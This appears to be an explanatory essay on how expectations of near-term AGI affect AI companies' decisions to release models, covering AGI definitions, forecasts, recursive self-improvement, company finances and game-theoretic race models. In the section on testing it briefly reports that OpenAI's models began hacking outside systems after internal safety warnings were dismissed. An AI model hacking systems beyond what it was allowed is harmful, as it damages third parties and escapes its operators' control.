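# How beliefs about near-term artificial general intelligence affect decisions to deploy AI widely

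## What does it mean to expect general intelligence soon, and who expects it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the cognitive work people do. Several frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, are trying to build it. Many of the people who fund, buy and regulate AI think these companies will succeed within a few years, and some think they already have. Researchers call an estimate of when AGI will arrive a timeline. Timelines matter even when they turn out to be wrong, because people act on them. A company may release a product early or stop hiring junior staff because of what its leaders think AI will do in 2028.

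It is harder to say what these people expect than when they expect it. The term "artificial general intelligence" is older than the companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes an early definition from the field of international security, written in 1997, which covered systems that could replace human intelligence in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations. Many other definitions have appeared since.

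### Three definitions of AGI

The best-known definition of AGI comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Its charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition compares AI with humans at paid work, but doesn't specify which tasks count or how many of them make "most".

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, so high scores on narrow tests do not suffice. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon'*, describes Hassabis's proposed Einstein Test, in which a system is trained only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it can derive general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915.

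The third definition is financial. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its partner and investor, reportedly counted systems as AGI only if they could outperform people at most commercially valuable work and also generate returns of around $100 billion for early investors. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, which cites the news site The Information for these terms, adds that OpenAI did not then expect an annual profit before 2029, so the threshold was years away regardless of what the models could do. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler (2026), *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

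The same system can count as AGI under one definition and not under another. Suppose a company builds an agent that keeps accounts, drafts contracts, writes software and answers customers better than the people who do these things now, and that such tasks make up most paid work. This agent is AGI under OpenAI's charter. If the same system were trained only on material from 1911 or earlier, it might summarise the physics of the day very competently but never arrive at general relativity, and it would then fail Hassabis's test. It would also fail the contract's test if three rivals sold equally good agents at close to cost, because nobody would earn anything like $100 billion.

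Forecasts of artificial general intelligence vary by decades depending on how it is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions in use. It also cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers put even odds on machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, and on the full automation of human labour by 2116. Some of that 69-year gap probably reflects a belief that employers would be slow to automate work that machines could already do. But the review also notes that changing the framing within a single definition can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years, so some of the gap comes from how the questions were worded.

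### From development to adoption

A forecast of AGI is usually about when the first capable system will exist somewhere. Most people would encounter it later, after a series of further decisions by different people.

| Stage | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a more capable model | Company leaders, and the investors who pay for compute (the chips, data centres and electricity) |
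| Internal use | The company puts its own models, including unreleased ones, to work on its research and operations | Company leaders, almost alone |
| Release | The company gives outsiders access, either at once or in stages | Company leaders, and governments where they have the power to review or block |
| Adoption | People, firms and public bodies build the model into their work | Customers, with governments as both buyers and regulators |

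Wide deployment here means making a system available to many users or building it into many workplaces and services, so it covers the last two rows. The rows are easy to confuse because "going faster" can mean developing AI faster, releasing it earlier or using it more widely. A decision-maker can do any one of these without the others. For example, a company can train a model as fast as possible but wait months to release it, and an employer can give last year's model to all its staff even if development has stopped.

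A company can use a more powerful AI model internally than the one it offers customers. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI had an unreleased model more powerful than the one it had just released, and that the unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics.

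Governments have less say over release than the table might suggest, and in practice the decision to release GPT-6 Astra that month rested with OpenAI. The American review that Brockman cited at the release was voluntary and disclaimed any power to require approval beforehand, and Europe had no pre-release check, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*.

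People also disagree about how long the later stages will take. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between a capability existing, its operational deployment, and the onset of large social effects. They cite the electrification of American factories, which raised productivity across whole sectors only two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads faster than electrical wiring. ChatGPT, for example, had 100 million users within two months of its launch. A capable enough AI might also help with its own rollout. Still, a computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may not disagree at all, because they are forecasting different stages in the table.

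### Recursive self-improvement

The second row, internal use, is much more important than it looks because of what is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable successors. The computer scientist I.J. Good described the idea in 1965, when he wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion." Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) retells this history.

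In this loop, a company's models take over part of the research, such as writing code or running experiments. This speeds up research, so the next model arrives sooner, is more capable, and can take over a larger part. Whether the process keeps accelerating or slows down depends on how fast AI can replace human researchers and on whether something else limits it, such as the supply of chips for experiments or the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement. Tom Davidson modelled this loop in 2023 with explicit assumptions about how readily AI substitutes for researchers and how quickly hardware and training get cheaper. Sarma and colleagues report that, under a wide range of those assumptions, the transition from AI that slightly speeds up research to AI that replaces the researchers might take a few years instead of decades.

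There are now some measurements to compare with the model. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite an estimate by METR that Anthropic, another frontier AI company, was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. They calculate that AI alone raised the pace to 1.7 times the old one, at which a year's research takes about seven months. The range is wide and the 80% is an acknowledged guess, so this is decent evidence that the loop has started but weak evidence about how far it will go. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern".

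Because of this loop, some forecasters now try to predict when AI research will be automated instead of when AGI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a round of questions devoted to the loop. On this view, the most important event would happen inside a company, possibly before the public had anything to adopt.

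### Who expects AGI, and when

Hassabis has shortened his AGI forecast over the course of 2026. In April he thought AGI was very likely within five years. In June he predicted three to five years, and in October he told *The Wall Street Journal* two to three, which points to 2028 or 2029. The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 traces these changes in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). Kanchwala cautions that other outlets quote longer windows from early in the year, so the exact path is uncertain, though its direction is not. Hassabis's company, Google DeepMind, also told the public that AGI was close when it opened a new institute in September, according to Constantin's *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026).

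Others say AGI has already arrived. Brockman closed the September briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" and said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to judge whether the new model qualified (Fried 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). OpenAI linked the claim to its charter's definition (Franzen 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Within days Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived" (Revell 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Nvidia's chips had trained OpenAI's new model. All these people sell AI or the means to make it, and some critics dismiss their claims as marketing. But they also know things that outsiders don't, including what the unreleased models can do.

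Forecasts from independent groups vary much more. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote on 10 November 2026 that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive during 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather keep its automated researchers and fire all its human ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Until that forecast, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member of the group with the shortest timelines, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

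The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is at the other end. It surveys AI experts, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. The early rounds included 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* presents the round on AGI timelines, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, gives the panel's median date as 2050.

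Well-informed people differ by more than twenty years partly because they set different standards for AGI and partly because they answered at different times. LEAP's question required AI to beat the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for no more than five times what a human costs, and its panel answered before the wave of mathematical results in the autumn. Forecasters on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, moved their estimate from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, on criteria that Sarma and colleagues consider easier to meet than most definitions. Yet the same reviewers find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different dates. Habit may also affect forecasts, because in a limited set of past predictions, forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they were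 asked, and LEAP's 2050 falls within that range.

Large surveys of researchers have underestimated the pace of progress. The 2047 date comes from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which gathered answers from 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. A similar survey a year earlier had given 2060. In December 2024, over 1,000 researchers answered a further round, and their median estimate was that AI would not solve an open mathematical problem on the scale of a Millennium Prize problem until about 2054. AI solved such a problem 21 months after that survey.

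That comparison comes from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which scored several groups' forecasts against the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders mostly overestimated it a little. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders promised in six months took six to eighteen. If Hassabis's two to three years also becomes one to three times as long, AGI arrives between 2028 and 2035. This is crude, and a record on benchmarks and revenue may not carry over to AGI itself. Todd had also argued for short timelines and was scoring his own forecasts along with everyone else's. But he reports his misses, as well as a finding that doesn't support the case for short timelines. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or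 economic output by now, so they misjudged AI development far more than its economic effects.

The best-known evidence for long timelines comes from a survey question about current methods. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's professional society, reported that 76% of 475 researchers thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce general intelligence. Its report listed weaknesses in long-term planning, generalising beyond the training data, memory and dealing with the physical world. Brookings cited the survey that July and added that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary technician.

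After the survey, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, reached 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, three years earlier than Todd's forecast, which had been more bullish than most. The Millennium Prize proof went further by solving a problem with no known answer. A respondent from 2025 might reply that the question concerned scaling alone, and that companies have since also relied heavily on reinforcement learning, more computation when answering, and software that lets models act as agents. That is fair, although all of these already existed in March 2025. A proof also doesn't test memory or physical skill. But the survey has proved a poor guide to how soon AI would do hard intellectual work, and the 76% shows what researchers thought in early 2025 but is weak evidence of what they think now.

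### A probability by a date

"AGI by 2030" leaves out what a decision-maker needs, which is the probability that AGI will have arrived by then. A full timeline is a curve that gives this probability for every year. A headline year reduces the curve to one point, and people choose different points. The median is the year when the probability reaches 50%. The mode is the single most likely year, which can be much earlier. Todd points out that *AI 2027*, the scenario that made the AI Futures Project known, took its title from something close to a mode. Many readers took it for a median. Some headline years aren't based on a curve at all. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" but didn't define AGI, and Lee asks how anyone could score that prediction a year later.

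A forecast reported only as the year with a 50% chance can hide a reason to prepare sooner. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked several groups by what year they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2065 in the group labelled "AGI", and 2023, 2048 and 2080 in the group labelled "PT-AI". The groups' 50% years were eight years apart, but their 10% years differed by only one, so their forecasts were nearly the same for anyone planning the next decade. Linear interpolation between the AGI group's first two answers gives a 20% chance by 2026 or 2027, which gave a reason to prepare by now that the 2040 figure alone did not.

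Averages can mislead even more. Across all respondents, the median year for a 50% chance was 2040 but the mean was 2081, because some people chose dates thousands of years away and nobody could choose a year in the past. Newer surveys also collect pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, stresses that both steps involve judgement, so a curve presented as "what experts think" partly reflects the analysts' choices.

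Why act on a 20% chance, when AGI will probably not come in time to matter? Because the size of the stakes counts along with the odds. Preparing makes sense when

probability × loss that preparation would avert > cost of preparing.

Suppose a government agency could spend $20 million on securing its systems against far more capable AI hackers, and that this would avert $250 million of damage if such AI arrives within three years. If the probability of that is 20%, the expected saving is $50 million, so the agency should spend the money. The same is true at any probability above 8%, so an official who believes 20% and a colleague who believes 60% can disagree about timelines and still both approve the spending. Sarma and colleagues make the same point with national defence, where planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing that it is likely. Waiting for certainty is also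 risky, because if the company leaders are right, there may be only one to four years left to prepare.

The $250 million is the weak part of this calculation. A 20% forecast doesn't show whether a given action would help, and the same reviewers suspect that this is one reason officials have made so little use of forecasts. They recommend conditional questions, which ask how a given action would change the risk, and triggers fixed in advance. In one of their examples, anyone planning on long timelines should reconsider once AI systems have automated more than half of AI research.

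The formula applies to gains as well as losses. An investor who sees a 20% chance of an enormous market in 2029 may pay a lot now for a place in it, while a security official with the same forecast may want AI development to slow down. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a survey also favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

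## Why might a company that expects AGI soon release AI earlier and more widely?

The leading AI companies release their models quickly. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 before the end of November. A company that expected AGI within three years could in principle sell nothing until then and use each model privately to help build the next one. Companies release their models mainly because they can't pay for the next one without customers, or at least without investors who have seen that they have customers. Expecting AGI soon makes the need for money more urgent. It also changes what a company stands to gain from early users, careful testing and staying ahead of its rivals.

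### Revenue pays for the next model

When a company releases a model, customers pay for it, and their spending helps to convince investors that people will want the next one. The company spends money from customers and investors on compute to train a more capable model, which brings in more customers. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, described this loop in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (January 2026). From 2023 to 2025, OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 to about 1.9 gigawatts, and its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. Both grew roughly tenfold, which fits the loop but doesn't prove it. OpenAI was losing money, so investors must have paid for much of that capacity, and the capacity may have increased revenue more than revenue paid for capacity.

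Any growing company wants revenue to invest, but one that expects AGI soon and wants to build it first needs that revenue sooner. If AGI arrives in 2028, only compute bought before then can help the company get there first, so revenue earned in 2031 would come too late. The company therefore has a reason to release now, even if waiting would earn it more in the long run.

Investors add to the pressure to release, because they pay for expected growth. In November OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). That was about 25 times its annualised revenue. At that ratio, a product that brought in another $1 billion a year would add about $25 billion to the company's valuation.

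A weak release may quickly threaten funding for the next model. GPT-6.2 had a disappointing debut, and OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and 20% below what it had hoped for. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, adds that the company was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. In late September it had reportedly wanted at least $30 billion, at a higher valuation. These accounts rest largely on anonymous sources, and investors may have had other worries.

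Pressure for revenue also affects who gets access. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called them a "last resort". Advertising gives a company a reason to keep free access as wide as possible, because it brings in revenue from people who pay nothing. By August the advertising business was on course for $1 billion a year, still far less than the company's losses of more than $10 billion a quarter.

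### Investment, revenue and losses in late 2026

Goldman Sachs estimates that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling up AI over the next five years, according to Mills (2026) in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*. OpenAI and Anthropic differ quite a lot in their ability to pay their share. The table compares their results for the third quarter of 2026 (July to September). Anthropic's figures come from its share prospectus, as reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI's come from investor documents that *The Wall Street Journal* reported on and 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) summarises.

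| July to September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | nearly 50% | about 47% |
| Operating loss | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin, which leaves out pay in shares | −109% | 15% |

Reports of OpenAI's loss vary between $10.9 billion and $13.5 billion because the lower figure leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares. Anthropic reported a net loss of $23.3 billion, but most of that is an accounting charge for the rise in value of notes that convert into its shares.

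A company signs very large compute contracts because it expects AI to be worth much more in a few years. Once it has signed, it needs customers to help cover the cost, even if its leaders later decide that AGI is further off than they thought. Anthropic, for example, has spending commitments of $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. In an earlier version of Anthropic's S-1 filing, Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found seven contracts worth $630 billion. Anthropic can't cancel 70% of that amount and must pay for the capacity whether or not it uses it.

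In the short run, though, Anthropic could afford to wait. On 30 September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover two years of operating expenses at the third quarter's rate with no revenue. A shortage of cash therefore can't explain why it would release any particular model this autumn. OpenAI is less able to wait, because it loses more than a dollar for every dollar it takes in.

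A stock market listing also puts pressure on a company to release new models. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November. The previous record was the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Anthropic's shares sold for $83 and closed the first day just above $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Investors who pay that much are counting on years of fast growth, and Mills argues that companies with such valuations have to keep offering better models to justify them. Shareholders can sell if a launch is delayed. OpenAI has postponed its own listing until 2027.

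### What early users are worth

Besides bringing in revenue, users show a company where its model fails, and the company can correct this in the next one. Users also form habits, and a firm that has connected its files to one assistant and trained its staff on it won't switch to another without a good reason. Once people use a product daily, its maker can deliver a better model to all of them overnight.

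OpenAI has been open about using wide release to learn from its users. It first launched ChatGPT as a "research preview" to find out what people would do with it. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, Friar (2026) wrote that better products generate "more demand, usage, and learning", which OpenAI then uses to improve its models and hardware. When OpenAI announced that it would merge ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and web browsing into one "superapp", it called the plan "a distribution and deployment strategy", as quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI raises $122 billion, touts $2 billion in revenue a month*.

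A company that expects AGI soon has more reason to win users early. If several companies reached AGI within a few months of one another in 2028, a company whose assistant most offices already used could offer them AGI on the first day, while its rivals would have to persuade each office to switch. Users won in 2026 would then be worth much more than the same users won in 2029, so a company might sensibly lose money on them until AGI arrived.

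Anthropic's existing customers have stayed and spent more. Its net revenue retention was about 900% in September, meaning that its customers from a year earlier were, as a group, spending about nine times as much. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers worth at least $100,000 a year, up from 950 a year before.

Customers switch between AI companies. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* described a constant "back and forth" between Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI recovered in the third quarter after releasing new models and cutting prices steeply, while Anthropic's growth slowed. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz partly blames the slowdown on the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals'. Price reductions and discounts also offset about $600 million of the revenue Anthropic gained from higher usage.

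The market hasn't settled, and a company can't count on keeping the users it wins by being early. If a delay leaves a company with an outdated model, it loses business almost at once, but it can win that business back with a better model a few months later.

### A short horizon and the value of testing

A good reputation benefits a company over years, because customers come back and regulators trust the company. Much safety testing also has delayed benefits, since it prevents failures that might not have happened for a long time. If AGI is about to transform the market, the company has less time to gain from either.

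An illustration with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. A product earns 1 unit a month for H months, until AGI reshapes the market. If the company releases it now, there is a 10% chance of a failure that ends all earnings from it. Six months of testing would cut that chance to 4% but cost six months of sales. The expected earnings are

release now: 0.9 × H

test first: 0.96 × (H − 6)

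Testing first earns more than releasing now only if 0.06 × H is greater than 5.76, so H must be more than 96 months, or eight years. If AGI is two years away (H = 24), releasing now earns 21.6 units and testing first earns 17.28. If it is ten years away (H = 120), releasing now earns 108 units and testing first earns 109.44. Two companies that agree about every risk could therefore choose differently only because they expect AGI at different times.

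Company leaders don't know H, but in this example only its average matters, because both formulas rise in a straight line with H. If a company thinks there is a two-thirds chance that H is 24 months and a one-third chance that it is 240 months, the average is 96 months, and the company has no reason to prefer either choice. Thinking that AGI will probably come soon therefore doesn't justify skipping the tests unless the company also thinks AGI is fairly unlikely to take much longer.

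The example also assumes that the company gets nothing once AGI arrives, but most of these companies expect the opposite. If the company also receives a prize V at the end unless its product has failed, releasing now is worth 0.9 × (H + V) and testing first is worth 0.96 × (H − 6 + V). Testing first is better if H + V exceeds 96. With AGI two years away, the prize only has to be worth more than 72 units, or six years of current earnings. Anyone who expects AGI to be enormously profitable will value the prize at more than that. A short timeline then favours testing first, because six more months of sales don't justify the added risk of losing the prize.

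That changes if a rival can take the prize while the company is testing. Suppose the prize is worth 200 units and the company has a 50% chance of winning it if it releases now and the product doesn't fail. Releasing now is worth 0.9 × (24 + 100) = 111.6. If six months of testing lowered the chance of winning to 45%, testing first would be worth only 0.96 × (18 + 90), or about 103.7. Even a drop to 49% would make releasing now the better choice. With a larger prize, testing first could still be better after a slightly larger drop. But with AGI two years away, testing first is always worse if the company loses more than a sixteenth of its chance of winning by waiting. Formal models of races cover this trade-off in much more detail.

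The example's most important omission is harm to other people. With H = 24 and no prize, the company gains 4.32 units by releasing now, while the chance of failure is six percentage points higher than it would be after testing. If a failure did more than 72 units of harm to others, the expected harm from that extra risk would exceed the company's gain, yet the company would still earn more by releasing now. Making companies pay for the harm they cause would only partly help. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The example also leaves out what customers gain from having the product six months earlier, failures that the company could repair, and staged release, in which a company gives access to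 a few users first and keeps testing while it earns.

There is little direct evidence that companies reason this way. The closest case is a *New York Times* report, described in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. But ordinary commercial pressure could have led them to do the same, whatever they believed about AGI. Around that time, Altman said that OpenAI would delay its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests that its leaders still cared about reputation.

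Fast progress can also cut testing short, even at a company that values testing. Anthropic told investors that its models might develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place (Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

### "Better us than them"

Some people build AI partly because they are afraid of it. They think AGI is coming soon whoever builds it, and that the first company to get there will have the most influence over how safe it is. They also believe they are more careful than their rivals, so the world will be safer if they lead. By this reasoning, selling a model widely improves safety because it brings in revenue for the compute they need to lead.

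The argument depends on short timelines. If AGI were thirty years away, a careful company could stay out of the race and do safety research, since today's leaders would probably have lost their lead by then.

Anthropic is the clearest example. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, yet the company builds some of the most capable models in the world. Its founders told prospective shareholders that they had started it largely "to help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers", and presented the sale of shares as a step towards reducing those dangers. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the core of the business plan is recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

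Governments and companies make the same argument about competition between countries. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, American companies and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead.

The argument can be right only if joining the race doesn't make it much more dangerous. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the careful company reaches AGI first and 20% if a rival does. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 20%. If it joins and has a 40% chance of winning, the risk falls to 16%. But its presence gives its rivals a reason to hurry. If this adds more than four percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the careful company has made the world less safe by joining. It is very hard to measure how much one more competitor makes the others hurry, and a company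 that wants to compete has an obvious motive to assume the effect is very small.

Another problem is that every competitor can believe it is the most careful. If five companies each believe this, at least four are wrong, but all five speed up.

The usual hope is that a careful company with a lead could slow down when the danger became serious and still be ahead. But the more than 1,200 AI company employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, which Axios describes, acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any company from slowing down alone. If they are right, a lead provides much less safety than the argument assumes. A defender of the argument could reply that a leading company also has more influence over laws and industry standards, and can push for an agreement under which everyone slows down.

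Competing may also change the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told Mills that people inside the AI companies keep asking themselves "Should we stop? Are we the good guys?" Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic has been losing allies in the AI safety movement since it became a public company worth more than $1 trillion.

Anthropic's founders prepared for pressure from shareholders. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they keep 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. But Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. These rules therefore protect the company much better from outside investors than from its founders' and employees' own desire to win.

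The argument that a careful company should lead ("better us than them") is mainly a reason to develop AI quickly. It supports early release only when the company needs the revenue, the users or the investors' confidence to stay ahead. Otherwise, the company could use its best model internally, keep its lead in research and sell an older model.

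## When do models of a race predict that companies trade safety for speed?

A careful company that joins the race to AGI may have to become less careful to win. Game theorists and economists have modelled this problem for more than a decade. In their models, the company that finishes first gets a large reward, and safety work takes time or money that could have gone into speed. Companies can cut safety under some conditions in every model, but those conditions vary a lot. They depend mainly on how soon the race will end and whether companies can respond to one another along the way.

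### One choice about safety

The simplest model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

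A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But each of the n teams had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now less likely to work. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

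s × e / µ = 1 / n, so s = µ / (e × n)

If this is greater than 1, every team is completely safe. Otherwise, teams take fewer precautions when they have more rivals or more enmity. They also take fewer when µ is small, because skill then counts for little and skimping on safety can decide the race.

Knowing more raises the probability of disaster in most cases. The table gives this probability, calculated from the formulas with µ = 2 and e = 1.

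| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that learns it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Halving the enmity lowers the 42% figure to 23%. However, when enmity and µ (the importance of capability) are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. Extra teams can also reduce the danger when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

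In this model, each team chooses once and then the race ends. The model doesn't account for when AGI arrives, so we can't use it to predict the effects of a short timeline.

### A near finish and a distant one

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the race over time. The race takes W rounds, and in each round a company develops AI either safely or unsafely. The companies share a market worth b per round in proportion to their speed, and whoever finishes first wins a much larger prize B. A safe company pays a cost each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe company pays nothing and moves at a higher speed s, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned. A company can also start safely and then copy its rival's last move. Companies tend to imitate whoever earns more rather than calculate the best strategy.

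The result depends on how soon a company can win. In the main examples, the prize is worth 10,000 and the current market is worth 4 per round. If the race takes 100 rounds, the prize averages 100 per round, so the current market hardly matters. If it takes a million rounds, the prize averages 0.01 per round, so nearly all of a company's payoff comes from the market.

In a short race, two safe companies split the prize. Two unsafe companies also split it, and they get there s times as fast, but each keeps its half only with probability 1 − p. Companies therefore earn more per round if both are safe when

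1 > (1 − p) × s, which means p > 1 − 1/s

That isn't enough to make them safe, because a safe company wins nothing against an unsafe one. Safe behaviour spreads only when p > 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78, and there are three outcomes:

| Probability of a setback | What companies do | What would earn them more on average |
|---|---|---|
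| Below 0.33 | Develop unsafely | Developing unsafely |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Develop unsafely | Developing safely |
| Above 0.78 | Develop safely | Developing safely |

With more than two companies, the middle range grows and the range in which companies choose safety voluntarily disappears, because a single unsafe company can win the race.

In a long race, the problem reverses. Safe companies mostly take over, even when the probability of a setback is low enough that companies would earn more on average by taking risks. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator needs to know which kind of race it faces, because rules that help in a short race can do harm in a long one. However, they measure welfare by the companies' own average earnings. If a setback also hurt the public, unsafe development could be a bad outcome even when the probability of a setback is below 0.33.

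Of all these models, this one bears most directly on what happens when companies expect AGI soon. In the model, W is the true length of the race, and companies need no forecast because they copy the most successful ones. If companies instead chose by expected earnings, the length they believe in would replace W, and a belief that AGI is near would lead them to cut corners on safety whether or not it was correct.

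### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter anyone

In the main version of that model, the company that takes the risk bears the loss. A catastrophe caused by AGI would probably harm everyone, but two recent papers argue that this shared danger may not make companies more cautious.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Once the market exceeds a critical size, the expected value of reaching AGI turns negative for the firms, but they race anyway. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

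Here is an example with invented numbers. A catastrophe costs each company 100, and AGI that works is worth 40 to the winner. The risk of catastrophe is 30% if one company builds AGI and 35% if two companies race, each with an equal chance of winning. One company's expected payoff is then:

| | Rival races | Rival stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Company races | −22 | −2 |
| Company stays out | −30 | 0 |

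Both companies would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a company that expects its rival to race loses less by racing too.

In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. With few competitors, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety.

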